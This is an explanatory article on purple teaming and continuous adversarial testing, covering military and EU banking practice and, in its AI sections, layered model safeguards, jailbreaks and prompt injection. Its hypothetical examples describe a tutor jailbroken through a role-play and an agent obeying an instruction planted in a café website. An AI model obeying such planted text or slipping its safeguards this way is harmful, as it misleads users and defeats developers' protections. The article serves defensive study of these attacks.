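# Purple teaming and continuous adversarial testing of AI models

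## Red teams, blue teams and what it means to combine them

Purple teaming is a form of security testing in which the people who attack a system, called the red team, work with the people who defend it, called the blue team. The red team has permission to break in, and the blue team tries to notice and stop the attacks. The two teams share their methods, which they would keep to themselves in an ordinary exercise, and every successful attack should lead to a tested fix. The idea comes from computer network security. Since about 2021, researchers and companies have also used the name for work on AI models, though not always for the same kind of work.

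### Red, blue and the report in between

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces red teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. The practice later spread to computer networks, airport security and, most recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

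*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as an authorised group that imitates a potential adversary's attack. Besides breaking in, the red team should demonstrate what works for the defenders. The blue team defends against real or simulated attacks over a significant period, under rules that a neutral "white team" referees. NIST also records "blue team" as a term for specialists who review a customer's network and recommend fixes, often before any red team arrives.

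Red and blue teams commonly do much of their work apart, and TechTarget's *An explanation of purple teaming* notes that each is often reluctant to share its methods. Some of that secrecy is useful, because defenders who suspect a test may depart from their normal procedures, so the exercise no longer measures how they would handle a real intruder. But a secret exercise usually ends with a written report that somebody still has to act on.

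The flaws that red teams find often go unfixed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed cybersecurity tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 on American weapons under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes one test in which the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that for some reason it had not been implemented, which they attributed to contractor error.

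A later audit suggests that the problem was widespread. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) revisited problems that the Pentagon's own auditors had raised in 2012. It found that military organisations were still not consistently fixing the flaws red teams found, or even entering the unfixed ones in a formal plan. According to the auditors, units had not worked out what a flaw meant for their mission, set aside money and staff for repairs, or passed the red team's report to the people concerned. No organisation in the department was responsible for making sure that repairs happened. More skilled red teams would not have solved these problems, and a friendlier debriefing would have helped only if someone in the room was responsible for the repairs.

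Some known flaws in weapons are left unfixed for defensible reasons. Officials on one programme had 21 days to apply a new patch, but testing it fully could take months, and a faulty patch in an aircraft or a missile could be catastrophic.

### Three separate choices

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, runs a scheme of simulated attacks on financial institutions. The bank's *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) describes purple teaming as a collaboration between red and blue teams in which every simulated attack is meant to directly improve detection, response and resilience. The term combines three choices that are useful to separate: how much the two teams tell each other, how often they test, and whether anyone repairs a flaw and then attacks it again.

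Purple teaming is named for the sharing between red and blue teams. With the least sharing, the blue team learns of the attack from a report weeks later. With the most, the red team replays its attack step by step while the blue team watches its own screens, sees which alarms fail to go off and adjusts them on the spot. An organisation can have both secrecy and sharing by doing one after the other. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for the European rules on testing banks, places the main joint exercise after the covert attack and states that the exercise does not replace the attack.

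How often teams test is a separate question from how closely they work together. The shorter of the two Dutch formats is fully joint but lasts a single day, about eight hours, in which red and blue replay the attack and go through what each side saw. In 2015, by contrast, the US Pacific Command approved a red team that would play a hostile force all year round. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, credited this team with helping the command find and fix mission-critical flaws that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. A later DOT&E account contrasts such long operations with exercises of one to two weeks and explains that the extra time lets red teams work more stealthily. That stealth is close to the opposite of the sharing in the Dutch format. The American case suggests that continuous testing can still lead to repairs when it isn't joint.

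Repair and retest is the step organisations most easily skip. The Dutch guide requires teams to document improvements for a repair plan, but replaying the attack to check that they work is optional. DOT&E's assessment teams followed a stricter routine, which DOT&E (2019) called "find-fix-verify". They fully disclosed how they had found and exploited each flaw, offered a "Green Team" to help develop the fix, and returned later to check whether the same attack still worked.

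AI developers can easily retest a model because they can store an attack as text and run it again. A set of past attacks that is rerun after every change is called a regression suite. OpenAI used this kind of testing on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to check whether jailbreaks (attacks on the model's safety rules) from earlier rounds of testing still worked. Passing such a test shows that the old attacks have stopped working, but a reworded or new attack may still work, so OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

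Separating these practices matters when judging evidence. If a company's systems hold up better after it adopts purple teaming, the improvement might come from the shared information, the extra rounds of testing, or a new requirement that someone fix the flaws. A company that tests all year will find more flaws, but its systems won't become more secure unless it fixes what it finds.

### What an AI blue team defends

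For an AI model, the blue team is everyone who builds, runs and repairs its defences, or safeguards. These come in layers, and a single request, such as one asking a chatbot to help plan an attack on a crowd, can go through all of them.

A classifier, a separate model that scores text and blocks or flags what looks harmful, may check the request first. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its model Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. A blocked request can go to another model instead of being refused outright. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the newsletter Interconnects, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that it hands such requests to another of its models, Opus 4.8, and that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. Interconnects also found the filters "quite sensitive" and at times frustrating for users, a common drawback of stricter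 classifiers.

If the request gets past the input classifier, it reaches the main model, which developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. They should still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, without operational detail. OpenAI concedes that the line between the two can be subtle. If the model writes a harmful answer anyway, an output classifier can still block it before the user sees it.

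A question that seems harmless alone may look suspicious alongside others from the same account, so OpenAI runs automated systems over users' content and behaviour and sends what they flag to trained staff. The reviewers read the surrounding conversation and decide whether to dismiss the case, escalate it or act. The company can close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal. If reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. These measures may come too late to keep a harmful answer from the user, but they can stop further requests.

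Anyone reading a test result needs to know which of these layers the testers attacked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes jailbreak tests of the model without the classifiers that protect it in actual use. The company notes that these tests therefore measure only one layer. A developer can also change the other layers without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that keep it from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so an attack that works on one form may fail on the other. The layers also affect who has to attend a joint exercise, because different people often handle retraining a model, adjusting a classifier and closing an account.

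### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. For example, an AI homework tutor might be set to give hints but never answers. If a pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the tutor writes one with all the answers, the pupil has jailbroken it. A jailbreak that works across many harmful requests is called universal, and developers worry about it more than one that works on a single request.

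Prompt injection targets AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Say a user asks an agent to compare three cafés from their websites, and one site includes an instruction for any AI reading it to rank that café first. If the agent complies, the user gets a bad recommendation and doesn't know why.

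*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that jailbreaks and planted instructions differ in who controls the hostile text, which changes what a good defence looks like. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so refusing is enough. The café customer has done nothing wrong and still wants an answer, so an agent that halts at the first suspicious sentence stops the attack but leaves the customer without help. *PIPETTE* therefore measures three things: the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the planted instruction (the attack success rate), the share of attacked tasks in which it still finishes the user's job, and the share of jobs it finishes when nobody is attacking. The last two are needed because a useless agent could also have a low attack success rate.

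The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. OpenAI calls the café case "indirect" prompt injection and keeps "direct" for users who try to override a developer's instructions, which is more or less what the pupil did to the tutor. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection more loosely, as disguising malicious instructions as harmless input. Asking who wrote the hostile text usually clears up the confusion.

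Both attacks exploit parts of the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can influence a system. Verma and colleagues map it for language models. It includes the prompt box, which anyone can use, the documents and web pages a model retrieves, and the training data, which few besides insiders or state agencies could tamper with. They argue that a red team has to test the whole application, not just the model. This is also a reason to keep testing after release, since connecting an unchanged model to someone's inbox gives attackers a new way in.

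### How the term reached AI

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) was an early proposal to apply information security's colour wheel of teams to machine learning. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it and a blue team works out defences. Teams with mixed colours pass knowledge between these three. The orange team teaches the builders how attackers think, the green team builds the defences into the model, and the purple team turns each successful attack into a defensive strategy and maintains a set of standard attacks for the others to test against. Some of the details have aged well, including the recommendation that developers keep a running list of known exploits and report any attack they cannot fix without hurting performance to a review board as an open risk. Kalin and colleagues also recognised that a security patch in machine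 learning "may look a lot like a new model", which makes repair slower and less predictable than in ordinary software. But they ran no experiment, so the paper gives no evidence that dividing the work this way helps.

The name reached a much wider public in December 2023 with Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*. Meta, which makes the openly downloadable Llama models, chose purple because it believed developers needed both attacking and defending "postures". It released a set of benchmarks for cybersecurity risk, including how often a model suggests insecure code, and Llama Guard, a classifier that developers can use to check the inputs and outputs of their own models. Developers could use these in a joint exercise, but the launch itself did not bring a red team and a blue team together, set a schedule for testing or require anyone to fix anything.

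Later work moved closer to the original sense, partly out of dissatisfaction with red teaming alone. *BlueCodeAgent* (2025), a project on defending AI systems that write code, criticizes most red-teaming research for exposing risks without using the findings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a concern among researchers that red teaming is sometimes more a performance than a way to reduce risk, and points to "violet teaming", another name for combining attack and repair. By November 2026, He and colleagues were using "purple-teaming" for a process that involves hardly any people, in which one AI model generates attacks and developers train another to resist them. This process still links attack to repair but mostly lacks the conversation between attackers and defenders.

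A developer that advertises purple teaming may mean a meeting, a toolkit or a training loop. Most of these cost more than the more familiar pre-release campaign, a red-team exercise of fixed length run once before a model is launched. To justify the extra cost, they should leave fewer working attacks against the system people use, and the fixes should still work after the system next changes. Do joint exercises and continued testing after release make AI models safer, in this sense, than a single pre-release campaign?

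## How a purple-team exercise runs in cybersecurity

In a purple-team exercise on a company's network, the red team carries out one attack technique at a time while the blue team watches. SCYTHE, which sells software for such exercises, calls this a "full knowledge" assessment in its guide, *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021). The attackers explain each step as they take it, and the defenders show what they can see of it. In the most formal version, which the European Central Bank (ECB) developed for banks, a long secret attack comes before the joint work.

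### The exercise cycle

The teams first choose which attacker to imitate. SCYTHE suggests asking which attackers have the intent, opportunity and capability to harm the organisation. A company that has never identified these attackers can use a ready-made plan based on a well-documented group, but the exercise will be less useful.

Next, the teams look up that group's methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour drawn from real incidents. *From Promise to Peril* (2025), a paper on red and blue teaming, notes that government, industry and academia have widely adopted the catalogue. It has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Each tactic contains techniques for achieving it, such as sending an employee a malicious link to get in. A procedure is the exact steps a particular group took to carry out a technique. SCYTHE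 prefers to test procedures, because a red team that knows only a technique's name has to pick a generic version, and defences that catch that version may miss the one the group used.

A company without its own intelligence analysts can choose which attack techniques to test from a published report. SANS, a security training organisation, demonstrates this with a report from the firm Red Canary that already links each behaviour to the catalogue. Before the attack, SANS has people from different parts of management discuss what they expect the defences to do about each technique. If a technique then gets through, the company can tell whether this is a gap it already knew about or a failure of something it relied on to raise an alert.

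SANS's *Purple Team Interacting Poster Walkthrough* describes the rest of the cycle. The red team runs the technique while sharing its screen. The blue team follows its usual process for detecting and responding to attacks, and shares its screen to show the traces it finds. Detection engineers, who write the rules that turn log entries into alerts, then look for changes that would make the attack easier to see. Finally, the group repeats the attack, records the new result and moves on to the next technique.

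For each run, the teams record whether the defences blocked the technique, logged it or raised an alert. SCYTHE's exercise reports list all three, along with how fast the team responded. A log entry may sit unread for months, while an alert brings the attack to an analyst's attention. A block without an alert can still be a problem, because the attacker may be inside the network and free to try something else, with nobody looking for them.

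The ECB's purple-teaming guidance divides the failures into finer categories, each of which needs a different fix. Some attacks leave no trace in the logs, so the company needs new logging before any detection rule can work. Others appear in the logs but set off no alarm, so the company usually has to write or adjust a rule. Sometimes the alarm goes off but staff mishandle it, which a better rule won't fix. The guidance also covers responses that fail, and responses that block the attacker's route but don't keep the attacker from the goal.

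SCYTHE expects organisations to begin with occasional exercises and later make them routine. Teams then go through the same sequence of discussion, attack and repair whenever a new attack procedure is discovered, without waiting for the next scheduled exercise.

### From a missed alert to a tested fix

A simple repair can fail. Suppose an intruder gets into an employee's email account and sets it to forward incoming messages to an outside address. The intruder may keep reading the mail even after the employee changes the password.

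The company's security team is sure it would get an alert. The red team logs into a test account, turns on forwarding and sends the account a message, which arrives in the outside mailbox a few seconds later. Nothing blocks the attack, and no alert appears. When the blue team searches, it finds that the mail server logged the change, but nobody had connected this kind of record to the system that raises alerts.

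A detection engineer connects the records and writes a rule that raises an alert whenever an account starts forwarding mail outside the company. She first tests the rule on last month's records and gets 60 hits, nearly all from staff who forward invoices to the company's accountants. Analysts would soon learn to ignore an alert with so many false alarms, so she exempts the accountants' address.

The red team repeats the attack, and this time the alert appears. The analyst follows the written procedure, which is to email the account's owner and ask whether they set up the forwarding. But an intruder who controls the account can answer yes. The team changes the procedure so that analysts phone the owner instead, and runs the attack a third time. The analyst phones, switches off the forwarding and locks the intruder out.

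The red team then tries a variation that forwards only messages mentioning a payment. The mail server records this as a different kind of event, and the new rule misses it. The engineer widens the rule, and it catches both versions in another run. The team adds both attacks, with their expected results, to its regression suite. If a software update later renames a field that the rule depends on, the next rerun will fail and alert the company.

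The accountants' exemption is still a gap, because an intruder who also broke into their systems could use it. The team should record it as an accepted risk.

TrustedSec, a security consultancy, gives an example in which an exercise reveals that nobody is monitoring a company's data backups. The company adds alerts and better logging, and holds a discussion exercise on that risk. TrustedSec says the process also includes retesting, which is repeated until detection and response are robust.

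### Measuring a defence and improving it

The successful runs in the email example don't show that the company would catch a real intruder, because the analyst knew that an attack was coming and which account to watch. To find out how the defence performs on an ordinary day, the red team has to attack without warning. SANS describes the red team's goal as assessing how well the blue team prevents and detects attacks, and the purple team's goal as improving how well it does so.

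The paper *MEGA-PT* (2024) formalises the goal of improvement by modelling security testing as a game. The defender first chooses a defence, and the attacker replies with the best attack against it. The best defence is the one that leaves the defender best off after that reply. In practice, the defender tries a defence, observes the worst attack that gets through and adjusts. By this standard, rerunning the old attack is a weak test of a repair. The variation on the email attack was a stronger test because the red team chose it after seeing the new rule.

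### The European rules for banks

European Union law now requires certain financial firms to go through a secret test and then a joint one. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required firms selected by the authorities to undergo a "threat-led penetration test", a simulated attack on live systems modelled on groups likely to target the firm. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, the large banks that the ECB itself supervises must be tested at least every three years, though the ECB can change this interval.

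The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. They apply, for example, to systemically important banks and to payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm if its importance or its risks do not justify a test.

The Commission based the regulation on an existing scheme, Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU). The scheme's current handbook, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains in practical detail how to run a test that satisfies the law, though the handbook itself is not binding. It divides the work among five parties.

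| Party | Who they are | What they do | Do they know about the secret attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | A small group, mainly staff of the tested firm | Manages the test and its risks, hires the outside specialists | Yes |
| Test manager | An official from the responsible authority | Approves plans, checks that the test follows the rules, can declare it invalid | Yes |
| Threat-intelligence provider | Outside specialists | Studies who might attack the firm and how, proposes scenarios | Yes |
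| Red team | Professional testers, always external for the large banks under ECB supervision | Attacks the firm's live systems and logs every action | Yes |
| Blue team | The firm's defenders, including suppliers' staff | Defends as usual, later reports what it saw and joins the replay | Not until the active phase is over |

The intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks gathering information on the firm and its likely attackers. The head of the control team then picks at least three scenarios. Each scenario has "flags", which are targets inside the firm's important systems that the red team will try to reach. The red team has at least twelve weeks to try, and reports to the control team and the test manager at least once a week.

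A real attacker might prepare for months and can ignore laws and contracts. To make up for this, the control team can give a red team that gets stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. According to the ECB's handbook, a leg-up should not hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The control team also has to record the help, and anyone reading the results needs that record. A red team that reaches a payment system after being let into the network has shown a weakness inside the network, but has not shown that an outsider could have got that far.

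The blue team doesn't know about the test, because the European Commission wants the conditions to be realistic. To keep it secret, everyone involved uses a code name where possible, and the control team stays as small as it can. The control team also needs someone who will hear what the blue team detects, partly so that it can step in before the defenders escalate a simulated attack too far.

### When the secret gets out

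The blue team may well notice something during twelve weeks of attacks, but the test can often still continue in secret. The control team might pass the activity off as a routine local security test, or pause the attack until the defenders relax. The ECB's guidance warns that a common mistake is to resume after a pause with the same methods the blue team has already caught.

Sometimes secrecy becomes impossible or dangerous. A real attack may begin during the test, and the defenders need to tell the testers from the real attackers. The blue team may be about to shut down a critical system to stop what it believes are criminals, or may already have called the police. The regulation allows the head of the control team to suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or important services. If there is no other way to continue, and the authority agrees first, the test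 can go on as "limited purple teaming", with the blue team informed.

Limited purple teaming is a last resort because once the defenders know about an attack, the firm cannot find out whether they would have noticed it on their own. Abandoning the test would waste months of preparation, so the rules allow a less informative test instead. The time spent on limited purple teaming counts towards the twelve weeks, so two firms can both complete a valid test even if one faced a shorter secret attack. The summary report has to state whether limited purple teaming took place and under what conditions.

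"Catch-and-release" is a form of limited purple teaming. It suits the late stages of a test, when the red team has broken into important systems but the blue team keeps catching it and blocking its accounts. The red, blue and control teams open a dedicated channel and agree which machines the arrangement covers. When the blue team spots suspicious activity on those machines, it asks the red team whether it is responsible. If so, the blue team can release the blocked account or machine so that the attack can continue. If not, the blue team may have found a real intruder. The blue team knows that a test is under way but not necessarily which scenarios it covers, so its detections still have some value as evidence.

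The regulation also permits "war gaming". In the ECB's version, the blue team knows which flags the red team is after and tries to protect them. In a "collaborative proof-of-concept", the two teams work together to show that a risky step would succeed, perhaps with dummy data or a separate test system.

### After the secret attack

When the active phase ends, the control team tells the blue team about the attack. The red team has four weeks to write its report. The blue team then writes its own, comparing its detections and log entries with the attackers' steps, and the two teams replay the attack together.

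After the replay of what happened, the purple-team exercise can explore what else might have happened. The teams may try an attack that was too risky to attempt in secret or that the red team thought of too late. They can do this on live systems or as a discussion around a table, and a discussion makes it easier to include senior managers. The ECB's guidance acknowledges that defenders who have just spent three months under attack may find it hard to start cooperating with the red team. It recommends that the red team go first, by explaining its methods and crediting what the defenders did well.

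Article 12(5) of the regulation makes the exercise compulsory, stating that the control team "shall also conduct a purple teaming exercise" on topics that the red and blue teams choose together. The article's preceding sentence sets a ten-week deadline for the replay, but the sentence on purple teaming has no deadline of its own. The ECB's handbook and guidance clarify that the purple-team exercise must also take place within ten weeks of the end of active testing.

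Purple teaming was a much smaller part of the scheme at first. The ECB's original *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) said that a purple-team element "can be added" to the replay. By August 2022, testers had run more than 75 TIBER tests, and those involved were asking for guidance on how to include purple teaming, according to the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022). The ECB's resulting *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) called it "optional but highly recommended" after the secret phase and noted that some jurisdictions already required it. The framework's January 2025 update made purple teaming mandatory to match the new EU rules, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

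This history shows that people who run such tests came to value the joint exercise. The ECB's guidance cites experience from earlier tests, which is some evidence that the exercise is useful, but it does not compare banks that held the exercise with banks that didn't. The 2022 document ruled out using the joint exercise in place of the secret attack, even as support for the exercise was growing, and the current guidance still rules this out.

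The firm must then write a repair plan that gives, for every weakness, the cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. Naming the staff responsible addresses one of the failures auditors found at the Pentagon. But the regulation's article on the plan does not require anyone to rerun the attack after the repair.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. The attestation does not certify that the firm is secure, and the ECB stresses that nobody passes or fails. The handbook describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Because the tests are three years apart, a bank could repair an alert after one test, break it in a software update a few months later and not find out until the next test. To find out sooner, the bank would need to save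 the attack and rerun it itself.

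## What the cybersecurity evidence shows

Some of the strongest evidence for continuous testing comes from the US Department of Defense, whose red teams have attacked its own networks for about two decades. Its testers report that teams given months find serious flaws that short exercises miss. There is less evidence for purple-team exercises, and much of it comes from firms that sell them.

### Months instead of weeks

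In fiscal year 2003, Congress told DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to begin yearly checks of how well military commands protected their information. DOT&E sent red teams into the commands' training exercises, but the teams worked under severe limits because commanders did not regard cyberattacks as part of what they were training for. In 2013, DOT&E and US Pacific Command agreed that one test a year was not enough. They planned a series of smaller events leading up to each major exercise, with a standing red team to play a hostile state.

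By 2016, US Northern Command also had a standing team. DOT&E reported that the standing teams had found serious flaws that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, and that repairs followed quickly.

A red team with months to work can get into one network, gain wider access rights there and move on to others. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal year 2023, describes an operation of about six months in which three red teams broke into networks at two commands, choosing targets using real intelligence about attackers. In such operations, the standing teams hand over their access to the red team that plays the enemy in the exercise. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), red teams have since used access gained at one command to prepare attacks in other parts of the world. A one-week test of a single headquarters would probably miss a route between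 commands.

Standing red teams can also test systems that appear between exercises. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the Pentagon quickly set up a new system for working from home. Travel had largely stopped, which halted many planned tests, but the standing red teams could work remotely. DOT&E reported in 2020 that the teams found configuration errors in the new system that would have let an attacker into the commands' unclassified networks. They alerted US Cyber Command, and the department's chief information officer issued instructions for fixing the errors.

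DOT&E's comparison of long and short tests has weaknesses. DOT&E describes the old exercises as both shorter and less realistic, and the limits on red teams had loosened by 2016. The standing teams had both more time and more freedom, so their effects can't be separated. DOT&E also funds the programme it praises. It keeps the details classified, so outsiders cannot count the flaws or judge how serious they were. However, the short exercises were also part of DOT&E's own programme, which makes its criticism of them more believable.

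### Does find-fix-verify work?

By 2016, the Pentagon's DOT&E considered its "find-fix-verify" routine, in which testers help repair a flaw and then retest it, a proven way to improve security quickly. It noted that some military networks and programmes had, for the first time, held off red teams imitating attackers of limited skill.

But the department had also been spending more on cybersecurity, installing patches faster and protecting passwords better. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Despite the improvement, red teams imitating a moderately skilled attacker routinely got in and stayed unnoticed for long periods.

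In 2019, DOT&E's specialists tested Tanium, a product for protecting individual computers, and found several problems. They kept testing while the developer tried out solutions and eventually delivered a better version. By 2020, Tanium was helping to protect more than two million of the department's computers. In another case, testers found so much wrong with a set of security gateways on the military's secret network that their findings contributed to a decision to shut the gateways down. The department also postponed new ones until fiscal year 2023.

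The closest thing to a before-and-after result is DOT&E's statement in the 2023 account that commands "almost always" do better at their next assessment. DOT&E credits the recommendations that follow every test, but it does not compare these commands with similar ones that received no recommendations, so the better results may reflect improvement across the whole department. In 2020, DOT&E made a related claim that commands which regularly trained under simulated cyberattack kept their missions going with fewer losses, but those commands may also have had better staff, or leaders who took the threat more seriously.

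Repeated tests are hard to compare unless the attackers stay equally good. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E observed that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Better defences would produce that result, but so would weaker red teams. DOT&E also said the teams needed more resources.

Preparation can also distort the results. That year, Navy ships under simulated attack reported more incidents than before. DOT&E counts this as progress and credits both a team of cyber defenders that works with the ships and the response plans the team hands out before each assessment. A crew that has just received a response plan may report more incidents than it would on an ordinary day.

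DOT&E also held purple-team events at several commands in 2025. Red teams looked for flaws and deliberately set off the defenders' alarms, while the people responsible for the systems made fixes in "near real-time". DOT&E's evidence that these events worked is "excellent feedback" from local defenders, which shows that the defenders valued the events but not how many attacks the repaired networks would stop.

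Purple teaming may speed up repairs. Carahsoft's *TechNet Cyber 2025 What You Missed*, a technology supplier's conference notes, summarises a talk by Randy Resnick, who led the Pentagon's move to "zero trust", in which users and devices must keep proving who they are even once inside the network. Resnick said that when a red team attacks first and a blue team makes repairs afterwards, the repairs often come nine months or more later, whereas purple teams could make them during the attack. He was describing his own programme, and the notes include no data. If he is right, joint work could help even when it finds no extra flaws, because real attackers would have months less to exploit the ones it does find.

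### Cheap tests, scarce testers

In 2020, DOT&E put the cost of its typical assessment at $400,000 to $800,000, which covered planning, the red team, intelligence about likely attackers, analysis and a report. Many of the assessments took place during large exercises that cost $8 million to $18 million each, so testing the cyber defences added roughly a twentieth to the cost.

These figures understate what the testing would cost elsewhere. The military was already paying for the exercise, which supplied the staff, the networks and a mission for the red team to disrupt. An organisation without one would have to create some of those conditions itself. DOT&E's list of what the money covers also omits repairs. Over the life of the programme, its teams had helped with repairs at 65 events held specifically for that purpose.

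Finding testers has been harder than funding individual tests. In 2016, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that demand for red teams within the Defense Department had more than doubled in seven years. Over the same period, many of the best testers left for private companies, which offered higher pay and a more relaxed workplace. The shortage delayed some tests and weakened others. It also left the remaining testers little time to train, so they fell behind the attackers they were supposed to imitate.

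In 2019, DOT&E described a widening gap between its red teams and the hackers who work for foreign states. A year later, a lack of experts was limiting the growth of the standing teams. By 2023, the red teams had lost so many experienced members that DOT&E expected recovery to take many years.

To get more out of the people it has, DOT&E brings in specialists from national laboratories, universities and industry, and has started buying tools to automate routine work. The standing teams also save some labour, because access gained in one long operation can be used in exercises at several commands. But a continuous programme still needs skilled attackers all year, and a tired or poorly trained red team may find nothing even when the system is vulnerable.

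### The programme after the 2025 cuts

The programme is still running and supported more than 70 assessment events in fiscal year 2025, including 16 assessments during exercises and six long-running red-team campaigns. DOT&E planned more such campaigns for 2026. However, fiscal year 2025 ended in September 2025, only four months after a large cut to DOT&E.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Hegseth argued that the office was slowing weapons delivery. GAO (2026), the congressional auditor, found that the staff cuts had limited how widely and deeply DOT&E could oversee weapons programmes.

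The cyber programme has regained most of the posts it lost. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that its authorised civilian posts fell from 10 in May 2025 to 5 in June, then rose to 9 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that DOT&E filled its new cyber and space units faster than most of the office. The people in these posts plan and oversee the assessments. The red teams mostly belong to the armed services and other defence agencies, which set their own budgets.

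At least one of those teams may disappear. The Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included no money for a red team that had supported the long-running campaigns, according to HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of federal budget documents. The Army wanted to concentrate on repairing flaws that earlier assessments had found. That is a reasonable priority given the long list of unrepaired flaws, but someone still has to attack the repaired systems to find out whether the repairs work.

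### What security firms measure

Companies that run purple-team exercises publish the kind of figures that the Pentagon mostly keeps secret. Security Risk Advisors (2026), a consultancy that sells such exercises, collected results from more than 160 of them. Its testers tried attack techniques more than 8,300 times, or about 50 times per exercise. For four techniques, the firm reported how often clients' systems recorded the attack and how often they raised an alert.

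| Technique | What the attacker does | Logged | Raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-the-ticket | Uses a stolen login credential to pose as someone else | 42% | 16% |
| Bulk SharePoint download | Copies large numbers of files from a shared document store | 70% | 24% |
| Scheduled task | Sets a program to run automatically, to keep a foothold | 66% | 27% |
| Command traffic over HTTPS | Controls a hacked machine through what looks like ordinary web traffic | 47% | 10% |

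In every row, the systems recorded the attack far more often than they raised an alert. For the bulk download, 70% of tests left a record but only 24% raised an alert. Security Risk Advisors blames part of this gap on the separation between compliance teams, which keep records to satisfy auditors, and security teams, which respond to attacks. Many of its clients could therefore improve by using their existing records better, without buying new sensors.

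The firm's figures are useful for finding weak spots, and the gap between logs and alerts is too wide for modest measurement errors to explain. But the figures come from organisations that chose to buy the tests, so they are weak evidence of how well other organisations would do. They also don't show how many of the missed attacks would have led to serious harm, since an attacker must complete several steps to succeed and a company that misses one may catch the next.

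### Do firms improve because they test?

Security Risk Advisors also reports that organisations holding two to four purple-team exercises a year did "significantly better". It concludes that regular testing matters more than a company's industry or budget. The announcement doesn't give the size of the difference, and the result could have several other explanations.

A company that pays for four exercises a year probably also has more security staff, newer software and managers who care about security, so it might have done well without the exercises. Companies that do badly may also stop buying tests, perhaps because they have no staff to act on the findings, which would leave the more capable companies in the group that tests often. To show that testing matters more than budget, the firm would at least have to compare companies with similar budgets that test at different rates.

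Results may also improve because a company practises against the same well-known techniques each time. This is useful, since many criminals use those techniques, but the company may be no better at noticing a method it has never seen. The figures also don't measure whether it suffers fewer break-ins.

A bank with 40 branches could run a fairer test by drawing lots to pick 20 for purple-team exercises this year, while the other 20 wait until next year. An outside red team would attack all 40 without warning before and after this year's exercises, using techniques that the exercises don't cover. If the first group improved clearly more than the second, better staff or keener managers would be an unlikely explanation, because chance decided which branches went first. The bank would have to keep the two groups from sharing what they learned, even though it would normally want every branch to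 have the fixes at once. Neither DOT&E nor Security Risk Advisors describes a comparison like this.

Some practitioners doubt that the usual purple team exercise achieves much. CSO Online's *The hard part of purple teaming starts after detection* (2026), a practitioner's column, argues that purple teaming has become a "transactional exercise" in which consultants look for a way past the defences, the client closes the resulting tickets, and both move on to the next job. According to the column, narrow scopes and short deadlines leave whole areas unexamined, yet managers take a clean report as proof of safety.

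The columnist describes two clients with very mature security. The consultants designed the attack with each client instead of running a standard exercise, and everyone involved could see which defences were in place. The red team got deep into both organisations. At one, a single alert warned that someone had gained administrator powers over the network, but no one had a plan for responding. The other client's defenders saw several signs of the attack but didn't act in time.

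These two cases were chosen by someone who sells a more thorough service, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do show that counting alerts can make a defence look better than it is. Both clients would have scored at least one success in a table like the one above, but neither stopped the attack. The column recommends rehearsing the response repeatedly. This supports regular exercises, but it also suggests that four a year may be less useful than expected if they are hurried.

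### From networks to AI models

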